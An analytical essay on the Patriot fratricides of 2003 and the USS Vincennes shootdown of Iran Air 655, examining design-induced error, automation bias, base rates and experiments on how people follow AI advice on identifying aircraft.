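The Defense Science Board's task force finished its work in June 2004, before the laboratory had reported anything. It identified three shortfalls. The first was technical. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly," as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. Another was situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Planners tended to assume that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links to do so did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone."

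The third shortfall the task force identified was the one the laboratory studied. The task force found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which a largely automatic system and trusting operators might be necessary. They were a poor match for a war with few Iraqi missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control. It was more cautious than the laboratory about causes, though, and wrote that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed. It also judged Patriot's defense against missiles a substantial success.

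The overall record depends on which engagements are counted. The task force counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of which were successes and one a probable success. In his 2007 report, Hawley added the two aircraft to make 11 engagements, of which 18 percent were fratricides. In his 2017 essay, he mistakenly called all 11 ballistic missile engagements, although the Tornado's symbol was for an anti-radiation missile.

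The television program *60 Minutes* gave a higher figure. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article about the broadcast, says that Patriots attacked friendly targets in three of the 12 times they were used. The extra case is probably an incident on March 24, in which an American F-16 pilot believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him and fired a missile at the battery. The Defense Science Board also counts this as a third fratricide incident, although the aircraft did the shooting. NBC News reported that Central Command officials credited Patriots with at least 10 Iraqi missiles, which conflicts with the task force's count of nine. It also reported a White House official's statement that the United States had fired 22 Patriots. That number may be consistent with 11 engagements, since a battery can fire more than one interceptor at a target, as happened to White.

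The best-supported count is therefore eleven engagements, two of them fratricides. The resulting 18 percent, which alarmed General Vane, depends on how many missiles Iraq fired, so it does not measure how often crews erred. With 90 real missiles and the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 2 percent. Measured against friendly flights, the rate was one aircraft in about 20,000. Judging the crews would require knowing how often the computer showed them a false missile and how often they rejected it.

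### The case against the machine

A defender of the crews could blame the equipment instead of psychology. The Tornado's transponder was broken, which had nothing to do with training at Fort Bliss, and the RAF Board was clear that an IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. IFF had a bad reputation even when it was working. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that described electronic means of identifying aircraft as having "low reliability."

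Patriot's radars may also have been creating false targets. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a longtime critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism. A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. If two Patriot batteries operate near each other in the same mode, a pulse from one can bounce off an aircraft and reach the other, which registers it as an echo of its own pulse. An echo that seems to arrive 0.1 milliseconds late puts the target about 15 kilometers too far away. Because the radar points upward, the false target also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol showed in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that at certain altitudes and battery spacings, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

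Postol acknowledged in his title that he was guessing, and he had to estimate the batteries' locations from an Army briefing slide. But Hawley's later statement that the F/A-18 track came from electromagnetic interference fits the guess, as do reports by Robert Riggs, a television journalist embedded with a Patriot unit. Riggs described crews seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labeled as missiles. The analyst John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had failed to anticipate such conflicts between batteries and had used Patriot in ways it had not trained for in peacetime.

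Interference between the radars would also weaken the most natural defense of the command center's decision, which is that two batteries had independently reported the same missile. If their radars were disturbing each other, both reports may have had the same cause, and the second should have added little confidence. The operators could not have known this unless someone had taught them that neighboring radars could interfere with each other.

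The laboratory did not deny that the machine had erred, but argued that the Army had known about misclassification from its own tests and had relied on the crews to catch it, while training them to trust the system. The hardware and crew needed to be reliable in combination, and nobody had measured that. The Defense Science Board's figures support this argument. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were possibly millions of occasions for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare machine error was likely to happen somewhere. Better hardware would make such errors rarer, but crews would still have to deal with the ones that remained.

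Design-induced error explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. A false track started the F/A-18 engagement, but the missile launched because of an order whose effect depended on a setting that the director could easily overlook. Commanders had created that arrangement less than two weeks earlier. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, even with the same crew, training and overly broad criteria. The Patriot's design made the crew's mistake likely once the transponder had failed, but it did not contribute to that failure. The mixed explanation, with one fault in the aircraft and another on the ground, therefore describes the Tornado accident well.

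The false tracks are also a problem for the strong form of the claim, that most competent crews would have made the same mistake. CBS-11, the Texas station Riggs worked for, reported hundreds of them and said the Army's published account of Patriot's performance left them out. The station was wrong or imprecise on at least one point, since it said both downed aircraft had appeared as ballistic missiles. But if its total is even roughly right, only a tiny share of the false tracks ended in a shootdown. We can't tell why from the total alone. Other crews with the same training and screens may have looked at their false tracks and held fire, in which case most crews did better than the two that fired. Or most of the false tracks may have vanished within seconds, not been headed toward anything a battery was defending, or appeared before the invasion, when crews had no reason to shoot.

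## The USS Vincennes: what the displays showed and what the crew reported

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported a fighter descending toward them, but the ship's system recorded an airliner climbing on a routine flight to Dubai. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who saw false symbols on their screens, the Vincennes crew had correct data in front of them. A malfunction therefore explains little here, and the argument is about why crew members reported something else.

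Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty finished his report in less than four weeks. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then added comments, and the three officers disagreed on important points.

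### Seven minutes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and displays that could follow several hundred ships and aircraft at once. The Navy had built the ship to defend aircraft carriers in the open ocean, but that morning it was fighting small boats in a narrow strait. At about 9:45 local time, an Iranian gunboat fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats.

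Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away, heading almost straight for the ship. An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy," following a rule that censors removed from the published report.

At about 10:20, the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had answered an IFF query in Mode II with the code 1100. Mode II is military, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 was sending only Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Another crew member attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on a large screen. Around the same time, a round stuck in one of the ship's two main guns, and the officer directing the surface fight turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep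 the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where Captain Will Rogers and his staff were working.

At 10:21, the crew told the regional commander that they would fire on the F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might send out. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the senior officers, began to say that it was losing altitude. Twenty to 30 seconds later, at about 10:24, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the Airbus 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

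The ship's tapes and the crew's accounts differ widely:

| Local time | Range (nautical miles) | What the system recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing; Mode III 6760 only | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |
| 10:22 | 25 | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet, then descending |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
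| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing; 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending; 445 knots |

The right-hand column includes memories that investigators collected days later, and some are probably of events after the launch. Thirty-three seconds after the missiles hit, the Airbus fell through 7,800 feet, and Fogarty concluded that one supervisor who remembered that altitude had been watching the plane fall. Others may have done the same or taken the figure from a message the ship sent that evening, which gave 7,800 feet and descending as fact. But neither possibility explains the coordinator's reports, because the officers around Rogers heard them before he fired.

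### The altitude on every console

The case for crew error is stronger here than in either Patriot shootdown. The head of the Aegis office at the Navy laboratory that analyzed the tapes said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had also seen an aircraft climbing and replying in Mode III. Anyone on the Vincennes who selected the airliner's track could read its correct altitude on the character readout, a small text panel on each operator's console.

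Crist concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading his panel when he reported a descent. He also criticized the captain's adviser on air threats, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies as Commander Lustig. Lustig passed the report of a descent to Rogers without checking it, although a quick look at the console in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who gave him the report.

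The crew missed other chances to identify the aircraft. After the Mode II announcement, the coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule but overlooked Flight 655, which was listed. The reference publisher EBSCO suggests that poor lighting and confusion over the area's four time zones may have contributed. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

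Rogers's critics can also ask why he was in the fight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) explains that President Reagan had authorized Navy ships that spring to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships, but not to retaliate afterward. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) says that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters and that, contrary to early accounts, it was not defending a merchant ship under attack. Fogarty accepted that the ship was defending itself, since the boats had fired on its helicopter and then closed in. But if Rogers took the ship into an unnecessary battle, he was partly responsible for the confusion that later counted in his favor.

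Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. He concluded that stress and "task fixation" could have contributed heavily to the accident, and that crew members might have unknowingly distorted information. He believed the coordinator had become convinced that he was watching an F-14 and had unconsciously changed the evidence to fit, which the medical officers called "scenario fulfillment."

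Fogarty found no negligence in these errors, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to Lustig. The official view was that a competent crew had made serious mistakes under the pressure of combat, which leaves open how much the equipment contributed.

The medical officers may have been less sure of their diagnosis than Fogarty was. Roberts quotes, from Rogers's memoir, a passage of their report in which they call it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays had suffered the same distortion. Rogers had an obvious interest in quoting this, and the objection holds only if the errors were independent. If each of five operators had a one-in-ten chance of misjudging the altitude, all five would do so independently only once in 100,000 times. But if four of them were repeating what they had heard from the fifth, the coordinator, the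 chance would be one in ten. The coordinator was reportedly yelling by the end, and Crowe doubted that the people who agreed with him had reached their conclusions separately.

### An altitude without a trend

Four large screens, each 42 inches square, gave Rogers and his senior officers their main picture of the battle. The screens could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, but not its altitude in real time. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless, but officers had to get it from the character readouts on their consoles. His list of what the readout showed includes altitude but not whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

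An operator therefore had to read the altitude twice and compare the figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving. The system recorded Flight 655 at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away and at 12,950 feet about 20 seconds later, when it was 10 miles away. During a gun battle, the operator would have had to remember the first number and notice that the second was 580 feet higher.

The missing trend does not explain why people reported altitudes that were thousands of feet too low. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or that he had mixed up the two numbers on his own panel. This fits the coordinator's memory that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported it losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would report if he took ranges of 11, 10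 and 9 miles for altitudes in thousands of feet. If either of Fogarty's suggestions is right, the mistake resembles those of the pilots who misread their altimeters in the 1940s. But this explains only the coordinator's figures, and other crew members remembered 7,800 feet at the same range.

### A reply from the airfield

The Mode II report has a more convincing design explanation. The identification supervisor read IFF replies on a separate device called the remote control indicator. When he selected an aircraft, the device collected replies from the area around it, but that area did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol on his console moved toward the ship while the device kept collecting replies from near the airfield.

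Any military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II code. Its signal might not normally have reached the ship, but that morning a layer of air near the sea surface was carrying radio signals unusually far. Aegis also automatically matched replies to aircraft, and it never matched a Mode II reply to Flight 655. The crew therefore had one source of IFF information that was right and another that could assign one aircraft's reply to a different aircraft. People who heard "Mode II" over the voice circuit could not tell which source the report came from.

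Anyone could have found this fault by inspecting the equipment before the accident, as with the wheel and flap controls in wartime aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the area follow the selected aircraft and review how it trained operators to use the device. However, nobody identified the aircraft that had replied, and Crist would only call the explanation plausible. The coordinator's second query also gave the crew a reason to doubt the first reply. Several people remembered the Mode III code as 6675, although the airliner was sending 6760. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall, but so many people are unlikely to have arrived at the same wrong number independently. They may have got it from a common source, such as the ship's message that evening, which also included it.

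### What the officers could see and hear

Once the large screen had an "F-14" label, Rogers's staff could see the crew's mistaken conclusion at a glance, but not the altitude that contradicted it. Operators could not use the radar picture to correct the label either, because they could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The screen in front of Lustig also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the center, well within the airway, but Rogers took this as evidence against its being an airliner because he believed that airliners normally kept exactly to the center line.

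Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. Those reports came over a voice circuit meant for a few senior people, but many other stations had joined it. The sound became so poor that the crew had to switch between two circuits. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended that the Navy separate crucial information from the rest and put it on the large screens, so the captain and his assistants would not have to keep looking back and forth.

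Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to report to other commanders by radio. The post that normally coordinated the ship's air defense went to an inexperienced officer who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist thought this removed a second check on the reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen the effect. Reason would call it a latent condition, but Rogers created it and was also the one who fired, so it does not automatically reduce his responsibility.

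Rogers took the aircraft's silence as evidence of hostility, but the warnings it had failed to answer were flawed. Fogarty counted nine, five of them on a military frequency. Those on the civilian emergency frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, and the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency because he was busy with his climb and with air traffic control. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one warning clearly applied to Flight 655. It came from the Sides, 40 seconds before the launch. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. In June, a British Airways flight turned as the USS Halyburton had directed and nearly hit another airliner.

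Crowe doubted that any of the errors changed the outcome. He argued that without the Mode II reply, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile," and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also argued that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal," and his argument is stronger. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because one expected sign of a fighter was missing, so a report that the aircraft was still climbing might have made him wait again. If Crowe was right, though, the label assigned at takeoff mattered more than any display. Labeling the aircraft that way would also be a flaw in the design of the procedures, since Bandar Abbas had ten airline flights scheduled that day.

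### Two numbers for one aircraft

A different explanation is that the crew read real data about the wrong aircraft. Ships in the area shared their radar tracks over a data link, and each track had a number. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474, but within a few minutes the flight's number changed to 4131. At 10:22, the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles to the southeast. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen the other aircraft's altitude and speed.

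In her Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) tested this explanation, which Rogers favored. She took her data from the unclassified version of Fogarty's report and from Senate testimony, and interviewed Rogers. She plotted altitude against range and against time, once from the system's recordings and once from the crew's recollections, and compared the two sets using correlation and regression. She then refined the set of recollections and repeated the comparison. She concluded that the results supported Rogers, and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

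According to Roberts's summary of Dotterway's thesis, the second aircraft was a descending A-6 attack jet from the carrier Forrestal, Aegis had transposed the two track numbers, and the crew had only about three minutes to notice. Roberts was the thesis's principal adviser, so her support is not independent. In *The Vincennes incident*, Roberts and Dotterway (1995) re-examined the unclassified data to see how far the transposition could have contributed. They presented it as one possible explanation and expected that some questions might never be fully answered.

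Fogarty's timeline gives the explanation some support. One operator remembered Flight 655 at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and said that it then began to descend. The airliner was actually at 8,400 feet, while the aircraft numbered 4474 was at 11,900. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, when the airliner was flying at about 380 knots and the other aircraft at 448.

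However, the timeline records only one operator calling up 4474 after another aircraft had taken the number, and only for five seconds. According to the timeline, the number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the coordinator began reporting a descent to the senior officers. The character readout also gave range and bearing, so anyone looking at the wrong aircraft would have seen that it was 110 miles away. The crew could have taken the range from a large screen and only the altitude from the readout, but there is no evidence that they did. The timeline also does not identify the second aircraft as an A-6 or show that it was descending.

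Dotterway's statistics cannot settle the question. If the altitudes the crew recalled fall as the range closes, the crew may have been reading the altitude of a descending A-6, mistaking ranges for altitudes, or remembering the airliner's fall. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the recalled altitudes with the A-6's recorded flight path.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over the data link because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not answer the argument about the reuse of 4474. According to Rogers, the investigators heard about the second aircraft, but Roberts found no evidence that they used the information in the final report. If Rogers is right, this was a particularly clear design-induced error, because the system gave the crew accurate figures under a number that had belonged to Flight 655 minutes earlier.

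### A warship should expect stress

In October 1988, five psychologists told a congressional committee that predictable failings of judgment under stress, made worse by complex technology, had contributed to the shootdown. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied large technical systems, accepted that stress had contributed but called it "in no way explanatory." He argued that warship designers should assume a crew will be frightened, confused and uncertain, and he saw no evidence that this crew was under more stress than one would expect in combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes a similar judgment, that the engagement "should not be viewed as atypical and exceptional."

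Rochlin argued that a warship that cannot work properly under such conditions has failed as a weapon system, even if its radar, computers and missiles all work. Fogarty and Crowe had both written that Aegis performed as designed. Rochlin considered this the most misleading claim, because the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis.

Rochlin thought Aegis had changed what officers did. He distinguished managing a battle, in which commanders revise their ideas as uncertain information comes in, from controlling it, in which they fit events to a model prepared in advance. On the aircraft carriers he had studied, equipment fed information to an officer who combined it into an overall picture. On the Vincennes, he argued, the missile system came first, and the captain mainly decided whether to let it fire. The crew had neither the time nor the training to consider other explanations,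 such as a late airliner. On this view, scenario fulfillment resulted from how the Navy had equipped and trained the crew, and only partly from the coordinator's state of mind.

Rochlin was right that designers cannot use stress as an excuse, but stress can still be part of the explanation, just as ice can cause a plane to crash even if the manufacturer should have fitted better de-icing equipment. His claim that the ship failed as a system is too broad to settle who or what was to blame, because it would also be true if a negligent officer had misused an excellent system. He called the difference between human action and equipment failure a matter of detail, but an inquiry has to establish that detail before it can choose between operator fault and design-induced error.

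The evidence for Rochlin's argument about training is mixed. In an exercise that May, the Vincennes had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near Clark Air Base in the Philippines, so the crew had practiced some of the interpretation that Rochlin thought was missing. But the ship had left for the Gulf at short notice and skipped two exercises that normally prepared ships for the region. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include aircraft that behaved like airliners among the simulated attackers.

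### The view from the Sides

Rochlin's main comparison was with the Sides, a less advanced ship whose crew, he wrote, had identified the airliner correctly in "precisely the same circumstances." The circumstances were in fact very different. The Sides was not in the gun battle or making violent turns. Flight 655 was on course to pass it at a distance, but was heading almost directly for the Vincennes. Rogers, unlike the captain of the Sides, was also responsible for air defense across the force.

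Fogarty recorded that the captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was not a threat after considering how close it would come to his own ship, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. The aircraft's distance from the Sides could not have reassured Rogers, and the reasoning about the F-14's ability to attack ships would have applied to a real F-14 too. The captain of the Sides may therefore have judged the aircraft harmless without recognizing it as an airliner.

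Two crew members on the Sides concluded that the aircraft was a regular passenger flight, and one remembered reporting this to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. Operators on the Sides therefore also had trouble getting a correct identification to their officers, but this did less harm because their captain saw no reason to fire. The released timeline does not show that anyone on the Sides passed this identification to the Vincennes.

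Crew members on the Sides remembered slightly different Mode III codes, but the released report does not record any of them remembering a Mode II reply or a descent. The airliner's behavior therefore did not make those errors on the Vincennes unavoidable. But the two ships differed in crew, equipment and situation, so comparing them cannot show which of the three caused the errors.

More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf region each week, yet in the month before the shootdown American ships there challenged 150 aircraft, of which only two were airliners. This suggests that crews could usually recognize an airliner, but many of those flights were relatively easy to identify because they flew high and did not come from Iran. To support the strong form of the claim, an inquiry would need to know how most competent crews would respond to a low-flying aircraft that had left a military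 airfield and was coming straight at them during a gun battle. Fogarty could study only one crew that had faced this. Testing others would mean putting them through the same seven minutes in a simulator, first with the original displays and then with better ones. The Navy did later run experiments with new displays.

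## Why people supervise automation badly

The crews of the Patriot batteries and the Vincennes were doing supervisory control, a task psychologists have long tested, though usually with other people and machines. The hardest part is noticing when a machine that is nearly always right is wrong. The strong form of the design-induced error claim needs evidence that most competent people would fail at this in those crews' position.

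### What a veto asks of the operator

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, prints all ten of Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation. The right-hand column below applies them to a weapon:

| Level | What the computer does | How a mistaken shot happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person picks the wrong target |
| 2–4 | Offers every option (2), a few (3) or one (4) | The person chooses a bad option |
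| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The person does nothing |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or if it decides to (9) | The person has no chance to prevent it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The person has no chance to prevent it |

A Patriot battery in automatic mode is at level six, and software that only advises is at levels two to four. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the US military reportedly used an advisory program, the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

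An operator at level five who is asleep or busy may let a real attacker through, but will not cause a mistaken shot. An operator at level six can prevent a mistaken shot only by noticing the engagement, finding a reason to doubt it and acting before time runs out.

### Boredom and divided attention

Hawley and colleagues cite research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Even highly motivated operators, the research found, have difficulty keeping their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The display gives them almost nothing to respond to, so nothing brings their attention back when it wanders. Designers often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what they are writing.

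In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Their participants supervised an automated system that monitored simulated engines, in some conditions while doing other tasks by hand. The system's reliability either stayed constant or varied. When participants had other tasks, those with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes than those with the varying one. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently with either system.

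That last result seems to contradict the half-hour limit, since people with nothing else to do should have been the most bored. They may have stayed alert because experimenters need enough failures in one session to measure how often people catch them, which gives participants something to watch for. A missile crew may go months without seeing a false track. If this explanation is right, the main danger is boredom on a quiet watch and competing work in a fight like the one the Vincennes was in.

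Shifting attention from a machine that rarely errs to work that will otherwise go wrong is sensible and usually works, although Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect "complacency," which makes it sound like a vice. The problem arises when the machine fails. The crew of Eastern Flight 401 were so occupied with a possible landing-gear fault that they did not notice their autopilot had disengaged, although the instruments showed the airliner descending, and it crashed in the Florida Everglades.

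A more reliable machine can make people worse at catching its errors. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more reliable machine can still be safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine errs once in 100 decisions and its operator misses a fifth of the errors, while a better machine errs once in 1,000 and its operator misses four-fifths. The first pair lets through one error in 500 decisions and the second one in 1,250. That improvement is much smaller than the better machine's designers would expect if they assumed an equally alert operator.

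Automation bias can also affect an operator who is paying attention to the screen. The danger depends on how often the machine is wrong, and that rate is easy to misjudge.

### When half the warnings are wrong

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 aircraft and missiles, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 99 percent of the hostile ones and mislabels 0.1 percent of the rest. On average, it produces these results:

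| | Labeled hostile | Labeled friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| **Friendly** | 10.0 | 9,980.0 | 9,990 |

The classifier makes about 10 mistakes in 10,000, so it is right 99.9 percent of the time. Yet it applies the label "hostile" about 20 times, and about half of those labels are wrong. Bayes's theorem gives the chance that a track labeled hostile really is hostile:

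(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.498

The two figures differ so much because nearly all the classifier's correct answers are friendly labels on friendly aircraft. A program that labeled every aircraft friendly would also be right 99.9 percent of the time, but it would never find an enemy. A crew told only the overall figure does not know how often an enemy label, the one it may have to fire on, is correct.

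The right amount of trust also changes with the situation. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, the same classifier would produce 990 correct hostile labels and about 9 wrong ones, so fewer than one in 100 hostile labels would be wrong. A crew that had rightly learned to trust the classifier during a heavy attack would trust it far too much when nearly all the aircraft were friendly.

Experience may not correct this. If the ten false labels are spread over dozens of batteries, most crews will never see one. They will see thousands of correct friendly labels, and if every hostile label in their drills is also correct, they will come to believe that the classifier does not make mistakes.

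Operators who see many false alarms learn to distrust the warnings. The National Research Council describes a warning system that detects 99.9 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in about 6 percent of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, only one alarm in 59 is real. Many operators learn to ignore such alarms or switch them off. In a laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, participants doing a tracking task responded more slowly to real alerts as the share of alerts that were real fell from 75 to 25 percent. A missile crew that responded slowly to a real attack might be killed. The council suggested telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the hazard is rare.

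A crew that knows half of its hostile labels are wrong still does not know which ones. If it ignored half of the labels at random, it would spare half the friendly aircraft but also half the attackers, and the friendly share of its targets would stay the same. To do better, it needs independent information. Suppose 20 tracks are labeled hostile and 10 of them are friendly aircraft. A second check clears nine of the friendly aircraft and wrongly clears one attacker. If the crew fired only at the tracks that were not cleared, it would hit nine attackers and one friendly aircraft. The friendly share of its targets would fall from a half to a tenth, but one more attacker would get through.

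### Losing the picture and the skill

To doubt a label, an operator needs some idea of what else is happening, and automation can weaken this situation awareness. According to the National Research Council, a machine may change what it is doing without alerting the operator, or may signal the change only by altering one character on a cluttered display. An operator who has stopped watching closely may miss even an obvious signal, and one who sees it may soon forget it, because people remember changes they made better than changes they only witnessed. Automation is also hard to follow when it does the job in a more complex way than a person would, because its actions do not fit the operator's mental model of the task.

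The council cites a 1980 study in which Whitfield and colleagues gave air traffic controllers a computer aid that proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. The controllers lost some of their mental picture of the traffic, and tended to use the computer's solutions when they were busy and short of time. Hawley and colleagues add that operators are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to step in when automation has taken them out of the work. At level six, those delays use up the time available for a veto.

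Operators' skills decay because automation gives them less practice. In experiments on simulated process control, Lee and Moray found that people chose automation when they trusted it more than their own skill, and manual control otherwise. Someone out of practice will therefore tend to rely on the machine more, and so practice even less.

In 1997, however, the evidence for a lasting loss of manual skill was weak. United Airlines had noticed that first officers on the DC-10 failed more often than expected when they trained as captains on the less automated Boeing 727. Fewer failed after the airline advised such officers to practice manual flying more. But these pilots were changing both aircraft and job, and the National Research Council knew of no objective evidence that prolonged use of automation made pilots or controllers worse at manual work.

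The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers install an automatic system because they think it will do the job better than a person, but they leave a person to check that it works properly and to take over when it can't. That person has to understand the process at least as well as the old manual operator did, but gets much less practice at running it. A missile operator may never have had the manual skill at all. The work left to the operator also tends to consist of the situations that designers found hardest to automate, so the operator may become more crucial as the system becomes more advanced.

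An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to make it obvious when they were drifting toward failure, even though engineers often admire people for failing gradually. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on the skills" of people who had once run them by hand, and asked where later operators would acquire those skills. The question applies to a Patriot operator in 2003, who had probably never run an air battle without a computer to classify the tracks. Simulators can provide some practice at working without automation, but they cannot prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has thought of.

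### Cadets, civilians and an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice on identifying military aircraft. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced on five with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they answered, received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

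Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that novices are somewhat averse to algorithms, that people with a little knowledge rely on them too much, and that people with more knowledge are better balanced.

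But changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias, because people who took good advice after a wrong answer also changed theirs. The participants also did little better than chance in practice. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, without any time limit or hidden features, and guessing would have given 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is almost guessing to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively.

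Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 percent for the civilians, and were harder to mislead. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in an estimated 8 percent of cases and the civilians in 18 percent. Those estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI.

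The paper's headline figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 percent, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The choice of rounds also casts doubt on the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (about 44 percent of 1,180, or about 519). They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it was counted as rejecting correct advice.

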